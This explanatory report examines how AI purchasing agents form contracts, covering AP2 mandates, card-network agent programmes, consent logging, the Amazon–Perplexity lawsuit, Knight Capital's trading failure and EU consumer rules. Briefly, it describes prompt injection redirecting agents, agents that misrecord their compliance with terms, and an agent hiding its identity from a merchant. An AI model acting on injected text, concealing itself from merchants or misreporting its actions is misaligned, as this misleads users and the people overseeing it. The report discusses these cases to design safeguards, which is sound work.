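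People seem comfortable with this approach. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would check at each stage until they trusted it. Anthropic's staff also intervened less as Claude Code improved, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

However, three hundred correct orders for printer paper are poor evidence that an agent can choose a lease, so the firm should keep separate records for different types of contract. It should also lower the agent's limits after a major update to the model, which can change how the agent chooses. And the firm may not discover some mistakes, such as an unwanted renewal clause, until after it has greatly raised the agent's limit.

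The agent's record is also almost no guide to very rare disasters. Suppose each contract has a one-in-10,000 chance of costing the firm $100,000. An agent could make several thousand such contracts without a problem, yet a $2 review that catches 80% of the bad ones would prevent an average loss of $8 per contract. For some contracts, therefore, the agent should always ask, however good its record is.

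## Can permission given in advance replace approval of each contract?

Permission given in advance can replace approval of each contract when the user can describe the purchase precisely before the agent starts. An instruction to buy a specific pair of shoes from a specific shop for under $100 leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, and software can check the order against the instruction. Advance permission works much less well for a holiday or a cleaning contract, because many important terms only appear when the agent finds an offer. Current technical standards can limit the price but have no ready-made limits for most other terms.

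The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, shows in detail how advance permission can work. The first version supported purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 also covers purchases in the user's absence, and has two kinds of mandate, each of which can be open or closed. Older descriptions use different names for the mandates. At launch, AP2 had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

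### What the user signs

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent shows the merchant a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and shows the payment companies a payment mandate, which covers how the agent may pay. A closed mandate approves one finished order, while an open mandate sets limits for an order that does not exist yet.

The shopping agent drafts the mandates, but a separate screen, called a trusted surface in AP2, shows them to the user for approval. This screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

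Once the user approves, the trusted surface adds a digital signature. Anyone with the right public key can then check who signed the mandate and whether it has changed since. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two signing arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the user's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the screen and signs with its own key.

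The second arrangement is simpler because the user needs no credential, but the signature is only the company's assurance that the user agreed. If the user later denies having seen the screen, the main evidence comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

### Buying with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent for a pair of trainers and stays to approve the order. The purchase then goes as follows:

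1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout document that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates for that order, and the trusted surface shows them to the user.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's digital wallet or another "credential provider", which checks it and returns a payment token.
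5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the order is still the one the user approved.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order, and the merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's checkout document. If anyone changes the price by even a cent, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the order. The user's approval therefore covers only the version they saw.

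This is ordinary confirmation with better evidence. AP2's designers accept that a traditional online checkout can often do the same job.

### Buying in the user's absence

In AP2's example of an open mandate, a user allows an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200. The permission expires after an hour. AP2's designers recommend that permission last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. That would rarely be as long as the six months that Amazon's auto-buy instruction lasts.

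Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must approve this and prove their identity. The signed mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones, without a person approving the final order.

| | User present | User absent |
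|---|---|---|
| What does the user see before the purchase? | The finished order | The limits |
| Who signs for the finished order? | The user or the agent's provider | The agent |
| What does the merchant check? | That the order is the one the user approved | That the order is within the limits |
| Who could notice a poor choice within the limits? | The user | Probably nobody |

The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against the open payment mandate. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, so an agent can't get past a limit through persuasion.

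These checks would have stopped the agent that ordered 1,000 pumps instead of 100. AP2's rule on items requires the quantities to match exactly, so under a mandate for 100 pumps, the larger order would fail before the supplier accepted it. For the manufacturer, this is much better than arguing afterwards about who bears the loss. But if the agent had misread the instruction and written 1,000 into the mandate, the order would pass every check, and only the person who approved the mandate could have caught the mistake.

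AP2 also separates what the merchant sees from what the payment companies see. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which doesn't normally go to the merchant. This could help prevent sellers from raising their prices after learning the buyer's budget, as they did in the negotiations Zhu and colleagues studied. It won't help if the agent reveals the budget in conversation, or if the merchant processes its own payments and so sees the payment mandate.

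An agent could also use one permission twice. AP2 forbids it from presenting a second order under the same open mandate unless the first has failed. The agent's own software has to enforce this rule, and payment companies may reject duplicates but don't have to. A user who approves one pair of trainers therefore still has some reason to check that the agent hasn't bought two.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

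AP2's designers tried to make agents safe to deal with even if nobody trusts them, and they let merchants decide which agents to accept. Visa and Mastercard also check the agent itself.

Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay through Agent Pay, the programme it launched in April 2025. An approved agent pays with a token instead of the card number, and the user can control what the agent may buy. Visa's Intelligent Commerce, launched at about the same time, also uses tokens and lets users set spending limits and conditions.

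Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps merchants identify an agent while it is still browsing. An approved agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature with a public key. A merchant that blocks unwanted bots can still let a customer's agent through.

The networks also want proof of the user's instructions. Under its programme, Visa receives information about what the user asked for, which it can use to control payments and help settle disputes. Mastercard worked with Google to develop a framework called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, says the framework lets users authorise and control an agent's actions and is compatible with AP2.

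Registration helps guard against impostors, but a properly registered agent can still order ten garden pumps instead of one. A record of the instruction can expose that mistake if someone compares it with the order.

Card networks also see only part of the contract. A normal card payment gives them the merchant and the amount, but not whether a fare is refundable. A network's $3,000 spending limit can stop a $3,500 payment, but not a $2,900 payment for a ticket the user would never have accepted.

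### The holiday under a mandate

Suppose the user who wanted a holiday for under $3,000 gives the agent an AP2 mandate. The agent has to turn the request into limits that software can check. The table shows what AP2's standard limits cover.

| What the user might care about | Can a standard limit check it? |
|---|---|
| The price | Yes |
| The seller | Yes, with a list of allowed merchants |
| The payment date | Yes |
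| No travel insurance | Yes, if the mandate lists the permitted items |
| The travel dates | Only by listing particular fares |
| A refundable fare | Only by listing particular fares |
| Automatic renewal of the insurance | No |
| Use of the traveller's data | No |

A user could easily misunderstand the date limit, which controls when the agent pays, not when the user travels. A mandate for the first week of December lets the agent buy a flight for March.

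Listing the permitted items works well for trainers, which have a product code. For a flight, the agent would have to list every acceptable fare in advance, and new fares would appear while it searched. Without the list, the airline's software would have no basis for rejecting the insurance. AP2's designers partly foresaw this. If a merchant is unsure what the user wants, for example because the request names no specific product, it can require the user to come back and confirm. Many holiday bookings would probably still end with the user approving a finished order.

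Even the price is hard to limit, because the holiday consists of several contracts. AP2's rule on items does not allow one list to be split across several checkouts, so the agent might need separate mandates for the flight, the hotel and the insurance. If each allowed $3,000, the agent could spend $9,000. The user could instead allow $1,500, $1,200 and $300, but then $200 saved on the flight couldn't pay for a better hotel. AP2 also has a budget limit that covers the total of several payments under one mandate, but it suits repeat purchases better than a bundle from different sellers.

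Confusion over units could also change the limit a user sets. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so $3,000 is written as 300,000. But its documentation gives 100.50 as an example of that limit, and it gives no unit for the budget limit, where the example is 1000.00. A developer who confused dollars with cents could turn a $3,000 limit into $30, which would only annoy the user, or into $300,000, which could let the agent spend far more than the user allowed.

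### Could a mandate cover the other terms?

Developers can add their own limits to AP2. To create one for refundable fares, they would have to name it, specify its data and define exactly how software should test it. Defining the test is the difficult part, because one airline may return the money, another may give a voucher, and a third may keep $150 of a $400 fare. The user probably has a view on which of these counts as refundable, but may not think about it until they see the offer.

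A new limit also needs the merchant's support. Under AP2, a merchant that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the order directly. This is safe, but a careful mandate could lead to more interruptions than a careless one, at least until many merchants recognise the same limits. Users might respond by dropping the limits that protect them.

The merchant can also record terms that the user's limits don't cover. In AP2's trainers example, the signed checkout document includes "30-day returns". An airline could put "non-refundable" in the same place, and the agent would accept the document on the user's behalf. Better records make disputes easier to settle, but they don't always help the user. If this user complained later, the airline could show a signed permission, a price within the limit and a clearly stated refund rule.

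### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone approved the mandate and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the person understood it. A user might approve "up to $3,000, any airline" in two seconds, and AP2 would produce the same proof as if they had thought about it for ten minutes.

There is still a good reason to ask for approval in advance. A user who signs one mandate for 50 orders of printer paper has one thing to read instead of 50, and is more likely to read it. But limits set in advance are abstract, and people can often see that a particular hotel is wrong for them more easily than they can write a rule that excludes it.

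A genuine signature on an agent's mandate doesn't prove that the agent has legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority or who is responsible for what it does. Suppose a junior employee approves a mandate that lets an agent sign a two-year lease. Every signature can be genuine even though the firm never allowed that employee to sign leases. The firm might still be bound under apparent authority, but the landlord can't determine that from the signatures.

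Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents as legal objects, each linked to a responsible person, and checking their actions against machine-readable legal rules in real time. A registry could make it easier to find someone to sue. But it would need the support of governments and businesses, and whoever wrote the rules would have to decide in advance what is acceptable, as the holidaymaker does.

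A signature proves less when the mandate is vague. AP2 allows an open mandate to set very few limits, or none on which items the agent can buy. Its designers argue that the limits cap the damage even if a malicious website manipulates the agent into a bad choice. This is true of anything the limits cover. But with a $3,000 limit and no list of items, the user can lose $3,000 on the wrong holiday, and the mandate will show that the agent stayed within its permission. A renewal charge could then take the loss above $3,000.

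### How does the user find out what the agent accepted?

A user who wasn't present for a purchase needs to be told about it. Under AP2, the merchant's receipt goes to the shopping agent, and the payment receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network. AP2 describes notifying the user as important and recommends that agents offer a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't require a notice after each purchase. It also leaves out rules on how long anyone must keep the records and how to retrieve them. The user may therefore have to ask the agent's provider for evidence against the agent.

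Another standard, the Legal Context Protocol, keeps a record of the merchant's terms and of what the agent accepted, according to PYMNTS. It also holds back expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. In the holiday example, the record could distinguish the total the user approved from the choices the agent made alone.

That distinction would help the user, but it might not get them a refund. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. The record might help more in a complaint to the agent's provider, because it could show that the agent added insurance nobody had requested.

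The protocol pauses for ordinary confirmation of selected purchases, so an agent could buy a cheap insurance policy that renews every year without triggering that pause. An agent that recorded the terms would already have the information it needed to stop for any important term the mandate doesn't mention.

Action logs have the broader purpose of showing what an agent did and when. To explain a contract, a log would need to include the user's instruction, the offer, the terms the agent opened and any alternatives it rejected. A list of the pages the agent visited would be far less useful.

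A log gives the user evidence, but it makes them aware of the agent's decisions only if they read it. Suppose a firm's agent makes 100 contracts a day and records its decision on 20 clauses in each. Reading a day's 2,000 entries at 20 seconds each would take about 11 hours. The firm will open the log after something goes wrong, when the deadline for cancelling may have passed.

A short message about the exceptions would do more for awareness than the full log, which would stay available for a dispute. After buying the holiday, the agent could write: "I booked a non-refundable fare and added insurance. You didn't ask for either. You can cancel the insurance until Friday." It is risky to let the agent alone decide entirely which exceptions to report, because it may leave out the insurance if it classed that purchase as acceptable. Separate software could compare the order with the mandate instead.

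### Keeping track of terms that change

Some contracts change after the agent accepts them. A software company might publish new terms in March for a subscription that an agent bought in January. The company and the user may disagree about whether the change is binding, but the user can't object if neither they nor their agent notices it.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), named after the Sanskrit word for consent, proposes a way for agents to keep track. Kadaboina, an independent researcher, once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had agreed to the terms, but not that they understood or followed them.

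Kadaboina therefore distinguishes proof of acceptance, a dated record that someone agreed, from proof of adherence, a record for each later action that cites the relevant clause and the agent's reason for going ahead. The proposal uses three kinds of record:

- A policy document contains the service's terms in a form that software can read. Each clause has its own identifier, and a clause that changes meaning gets a new one.
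- A consent record shows which version the agent considered, whether it understood each clause, and whether it disputes any of them. The agent can't skip a clause.
- An adherence event shows which clause the agent checked before an action, whether it decided to go ahead, refuse or refer the matter to someone else, and why.

Suppose the January terms let the user cancel with 30 days' notice and the March terms require 90. The cancellation clause would get a new identifier, so the agent could find the change without comparing two long documents. The agent's consent can be set to expire whenever the terms change, so that it has to decide again. A sensible mandate would require it to ask the user about any increase in the notice period.

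An agent can also accept some clauses and dispute others. The service must then block only the functions that depend on the disputed clauses. This works for data use, because an agent could refuse to let a service store its files and still use the functions that don't require storing them. Partial acceptance helps less with renewal or cancellation, because those clauses cover the whole contract.

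Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to verify nine properties of the process. One is that an agent never uses a service without first recording its consent. This is good evidence that the steps happen in the right order, but no evidence that the agent reads the clauses correctly, because the model checker doesn't test the language model's judgment.

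Kadaboina goes too far in claiming that proof of adherence proves compliance as well as agreement, because the agent writes the record itself. It might misread a clause and break the terms while recording a reason that looks sensible. Kadaboina acknowledges self-reporting as a limitation. An outside check of what the agent did would be stronger evidence than its explanation.

Most of Anumati also concerns whether the user's agent obeys the service's rules, such as a ban on storing its output. This matters to users, who may be liable for a breach. But checking whether the software company has kept its own promises would require different records.

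### How much of this is in use?

The card networks' programmes are the furthest along, and agents have made real purchases through both. AP2 has a published specification and working sample code, but the samples use simulated payment companies. Google's documentation describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as coming "in the near future".

Merchants can use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the wider shopping process. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes AP2 as an extension that works only if both the business and the shopping platform support it. A shopper whose agent supports AP2 can therefore still buy something without an AP2 mandate from a shop that supports UCP.

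The rules may also change again. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group responsible. According to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate both and develop them further, so neither is the common standard yet.

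Anumati is a research proposal. Kadaboina designed it to work with two common agent protocols without changing either, and has published a reference program with 35 tests. Both sides would still have to install it, and services would have to publish their terms in the new format. Blycha and colleagues' architecture is also a proposal, and they list testing it in practice among their open questions. Users would need to ask whether their own agent supports the Legal Context Protocol, since a normal checkout wouldn't make an agent keep such a record.

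### When the merchant refuses agents

A mandate records what the user allows, but a merchant may not want to deal with the agent at all. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the main American test case for that conflict.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

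Amazon described the assistant as a security risk that secretly entered customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Both could be right, because a shop can have good security reasons for refusing agents and also earn more from customers who browse.

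In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, regardless of what users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On that view, a user's mandate would have had almost no effect if the merchant refused the agent access.

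The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claim because the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They sent the case back to the district court, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In September they rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

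The decision makes it harder for a merchant to use anti-hacking law against a company whose agent acts for a willing customer, but it doesn't oblige the merchant to sell. According to Retail Insight Network, the court ruled only on the facts before it and didn't set general rules for AI agents or decide other kinds of liability.

By September 21 Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on November 20, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the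 judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet issued a final decision.

A mandate can't supply the merchant's consent. A merchant is generally free to turn down an order or block an agent. Under AP2, a merchant can choose to deal only with agents it trusts, or reply that it doesn't accept mandates.

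A seller can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. Hiding may let the agent complete the purchase, but a seller whose terms ban agents could then cancel the order or close the user's account, and the user may not know that the agent chose to hide. A user's mandate should therefore require the agent to identify itself when a seller asks, and to report any seller, such as Delta or United, that it had to leave out.

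## What can people control when contracts form faster than they can read?

People can decide in advance what the software may do, and they can later stop it from making more contracts. They can't read each contract in time, so their work becomes testing the system, setting its limits and responding to its alerts. Securities firms have worked this way for years under a legal duty to control their trading software, and a failure at one of them was expensive.

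### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on August 1.

A technician copied the code to only seven of the program's eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Knight settled without admitting or denying the commission's findings.

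The eighth server still had an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused Power Peg's on-switch for the new code, so on that server, orders meant for the new feature started Power Peg instead. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. But Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled.

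On August 1, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders. SMARS turned them into millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Staff could have prevented this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had until the market opened at 9:30 to act, but they generally didn't read these emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts.

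After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so a limit that could block orders would have ended the episode almost immediately.

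Knight's technology staff then made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

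### What the trading rules require

In 2010, the SEC adopted that rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the whole firm. The controls must also catch likely duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

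The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires a firm to test its trading algorithms separately from its live systems. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially updates it. The firm must also set advance limits on the price, value and number of orders and on the positions an algorithm can build up.

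The table compares some of these requirements, which came later and did not apply to Knight, with what Knight had.

| Control | EU requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the system | A designated person reviews each material change first | No second check |
| Limits on orders | Automatic blocks on unusual prices, values and volumes | A price limit that didn't cover these 212 orders |
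| Total exposure | Automatic blocks on orders that threaten the firm's risk limits | A $2 million limit with no power to block orders |
| Alerts | A warning to monitoring staff within five seconds | Emails that staff generally didn't read |
| Emergency stop | The ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | No procedure for halting SMARS |

The EU also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on.

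Both sets of rules still apply. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a separate rule on share prices and making matching changes to Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements and Delays Implementation* (2026). The repeal was still pending in September, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New "Innovation Exemption"*. The changes to Rule 15c3-5 would mainly update references to that separate rule, so the duty to set limits should remain.

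The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing in February on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). It is not binding, but it explains how ESMA expects firms to apply RTS 6. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out that a system can fall under the rules even if a person authorises every order. If software chose the price, quantity or timing, the system still needs testing and limits.

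### What is left for people to review

Neither set of rules requires a person to read every trade. People approve the software, choose its limits, watch for alerts and deal with the orders that the limits stop.

According to Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to use both hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, and soft blocks, which alert the trader, who can then look at the order. If an EU firm still wants to send an order that its controls blocked, the risk team must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The exception can cover only that trade. People therefore still review individual orders, but only a small number of unusual ones that are more likely to be worth the effort.

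Alerts can't replace automatic limits. At Knight's average speed, an alert that took five seconds to arrive would have come after about 7,400 trades, and more would have followed while someone read it. The limit has to stop the orders, and people who get the alert can then find out why the limit was triggered.

The EU rules also assign monitoring to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader. A trader making money from an algorithm has a reason to explain away a warning, so someone else needs the authority to challenge the trader.

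Reviewing a system can be as superficial as approving a contract without reading it. Rule 15c3-5 was in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate without noticing that it said only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

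Knight had received an earlier warning, too. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Trading firms still have similar weaknesses. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists problems it has found at firms in its guidance *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits too loosely for their business, or raised them during the day without getting approval or making sure they returned to normal. Others checked each control separately and missed the combined risk. The UK's financial regulator reviewed ten trading firms under its version of RTS 6 and found that most understood their duties but had shortcomings in governance, testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic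 trading controls*.

These findings don't show that the rules fail overall. A control that blocks a bad order rarely leads to an investigation, so nobody knows how many disasters like Knight's the rules have prevented.

### A purchasing agent with the same controls

The same approach could work for a purchasing agent. Suppose a factory lets an AI agent buy spare parts. It normally places about 40 orders a day worth $20,000 in total, and the busiest day of the past year came to $32,000. The factory sets four controls:

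- The agent can spend up to $2,500 per order.
- It can spend up to $40,000 per day.
- It can buy only from 60 approved suppliers, on terms the factory has already accepted.
- It halts if it tries to exceed the daily total or to place a fourth identical order in one day.

The table shows how these controls would handle five problems.

| What the agent does | What stops it | Amount committed by then |
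|---|---|---|
| Orders a $9,000 machine | The limit per order | Nothing |
| Orders from a fake supplier | The supplier list | Nothing |
| Repeats a $450 order every two seconds | The limit on identical orders | $1,350 |
| Places a different unnecessary $450 order every two seconds | The daily total | $39,600 |
| Buys 900 unsuitable bolts for $900 | Nothing | $900 |

The fourth problem most resembles Knight's. The agent places 88 small orders in just under three minutes before the daily total stops it. The fifth is a kind of mistake the factory has decided to tolerate, because finding it would mean reviewing every order.

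The daily total works only if the factory counts each order as soon as the agent sends it. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders, and the EU rules now require firms to include every order immediately. If the factory counted only paid invoices and its suppliers gave it 30 days to pay, the agent could order parts for a month before the total changed. The total should also cover every agent the factory uses. Otherwise, five agents with the same limit could spend $200,000 a day.

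After a halt, the agent should stay off until a named employee has found the cause. If the limit reset at midnight instead, an agent that went wrong on Friday could spend $120,000 by Sunday night.

A tighter daily limit of $25,000 would reduce the factory's possible loss, but it would also halt the agent on ordinary busy days, and staff might get used to raising the limit without checking first. FINRA recommends a set process for approving and recording temporary increases and for restoring the original limits. It also recommends that staff record why they released an order after a soft block, and that a supervisor check their reasons.

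Testing is harder with a language model than with older trading software, because an agent that passes a test on Monday might fail the same test on Tuesday. Macfarlanes reports that ESMA expects firms to account for this unpredictability when they design their blocks. The blocks can run on ordinary code outside the agent, which makes them much easier to test. For example, the factory could submit a dummy order for $2,501 and confirm that the block stops it.

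The factory also has to decide who watches the agent. If it followed the EU model, it would send alerts to the buyer in charge and to someone in finance who doesn't report to the buyer. The EU rules require monitoring whenever a firm is sending orders, but a factory may not want to pay for a night shift to watch an agent buy bolts. Leaving the agent unwatched is a realistic risk, since the Quoine trades happened overnight with the warnings turned off. The factory could instead give the agent a much lower limit at night or have it wait until morning.

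### Where the comparison breaks down

Numerical limits work well for securities because a company's shares of the same class are normally identical. Once a trader has chosen the share, the main things that can go wrong are the price, the quantity and whether the order is to buy or sell, and software can check all three. But a supply contract can also contain a liability cap, an exclusivity clause or an automatic renewal. If an agent spends $900 on bolts but also promises to buy all the factory's bolts from that supplier for two years, the order is still within every numerical limit.

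This is why the factory approves terms as well as suppliers, for example through framework agreements, and lets the agent choose only the part, price and quantity. If a supplier proposes different terms, the agent should pass the order to a person. The factory gives up some of the benefit of an agent that can negotiate, but its contracts stay simple enough for the limits to work.

Checking prices is also harder outside an exchange. Knight's price limit compared orders with the best current market prices, and even that limit had gaps. A custom-made gear has no market price. The factory could use the last price it paid as a benchmark, or require three quotes. But the last price may be years old, and the quotes may be less independent than they look if the suppliers' agents respond to the same signals.

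Exchanges also have their own controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements to manage volatility and suspend a member's access, and a policy for cancelling orders and completed transactions. If a trader's own controls fail, the venue may still limit the damage. A factory that buys from suppliers' websites has no such backup, and a supplier has little reason to question a large order that looks genuine. A business marketplace could add similar controls, but its members would have to accept its power to stop or cancel their deals.

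The biggest difference between securities trading and procurement is how much can be recovered after a halt. Even in securities trading, the EU's emergency stop covers only unexecuted orders, so it would not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades. But Knight could close its positions in a busy market, and its loss was about 7% of their combined value. A factory with 500 unwanted custom gears might recover only their scrap value. A dollar of mistaken orders can therefore cost much more in procurement than in share trading, which is a reason to set lower limits for custom goods.

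But goods take time to make and deliver, so a supplier that hasn't started work may agree to cancel, especially if the factory is a regular customer. The halt should switch the agent off and withdraw any offers that suppliers haven't accepted. Otherwise, a supplier could accept one an hour later and create a contract after the halt. In common-law countries, a buyer can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. The system should then give a named employee a list of the contracts already made, starting with the most expensive or those closest to delivery.

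A halt can also cause problems if the agent manages existing contracts. If it normally confirms deliveries, pays invoices and gives notice before subscriptions renew, switching it off completely could lead to late payments or a missed cancellation date. The EU rules require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing their outstanding orders and positions. The equivalent for the factory is to halt new purchases first and have someone ready to take over the agent's other work.

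## Should consumers have a right to confirm or object before they are bound?

Consumers should have a right to decide when their AI agent must ask them before making a contract, but requiring it to ask every time would suit few people. EU law currently gives consumers no general right to confirm or object before they are bound. The European Law Institute proposed such a right in 2025, and the European Commission proposed a different version in November 2026 as part of its Digital Fairness Act, but neither proposal is law.

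| Text | Status | Must an agent ask the consumer before it makes a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | In force | No general duty, though shops must inform consumers and label the order button |
| EU payment law | In force | Often, but only about the amount and the payee |
| UN Model Law on Automated Contracting | Binding only where a country enacts it | No |
| The Institute's model rules | A private body's proposal | The consumer must be able to confirm, object or opt out |
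| Digital Fairness Act | An official proposal | Yes, if the consumer chooses this or the agent's provider has a conflict of interest |

### What article 6 asks of suppliers

The European Law Institute's fellows adopted the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* on April 15, 2025. The rules have 25 articles in five chapters, and the drafters hope legislators will use them to update consumer law (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

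Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the four drafters, explained article 6 at a webinar in June 2025. She distinguished the contract in which a company supplies the assistant to a consumer from the later contract in which the assistant helps the consumer buy something. Article 6 puts a duty on the supplier of the assistant, so that the consumer keeps control over the later purchase. In the European Law Institute's summary of her talk, the supplier must do one of three things:

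- use a confirmation model, in which the assistant needs the consumer's approval
- use an objection model, in which the assistant goes ahead unless the consumer stops it
- allow the consumer to opt out entirely

The summary's wording of the third item leaves it unclear whether consumers can waive the two protections. They can if the item lets them opt out of being asked. If it only lets them opt out of having the assistant make contracts, they can turn that feature off but can't let the assistant buy without asking them. The second reading fits better with the Institute's description of article 6 as preserving the consumer's control, although a person who freely decides not to be asked is also exercising control.

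The summary gives no minimum length for the objection window. A ten-second window would give the consumer almost no protection, so any law based on this idea would need to set a minimum or require a reasonable time.

### Groceries and a two-minute fare

Suppose a household's agent reorders €60 of groceries every week. While searching for a flight, the same agent finds a non-refundable €300 fare that the airline will hold for two minutes.

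| Purchase and model | What must the consumer do? | What does silence mean? | What does waiting cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, confirmation | Approve every order | No delivery | Little, unless the delivery slots fill up |
| Groceries, objection | Object in the weeks they don't want the order | The order goes ahead | Little, because the agent can give a day's notice |
| Flight, confirmation | Approve within two minutes | No booking | The fare, if the answer is late |
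| Flight, objection | Object within two minutes | The consumer has bought the ticket | The fare, if the window is longer than two minutes |

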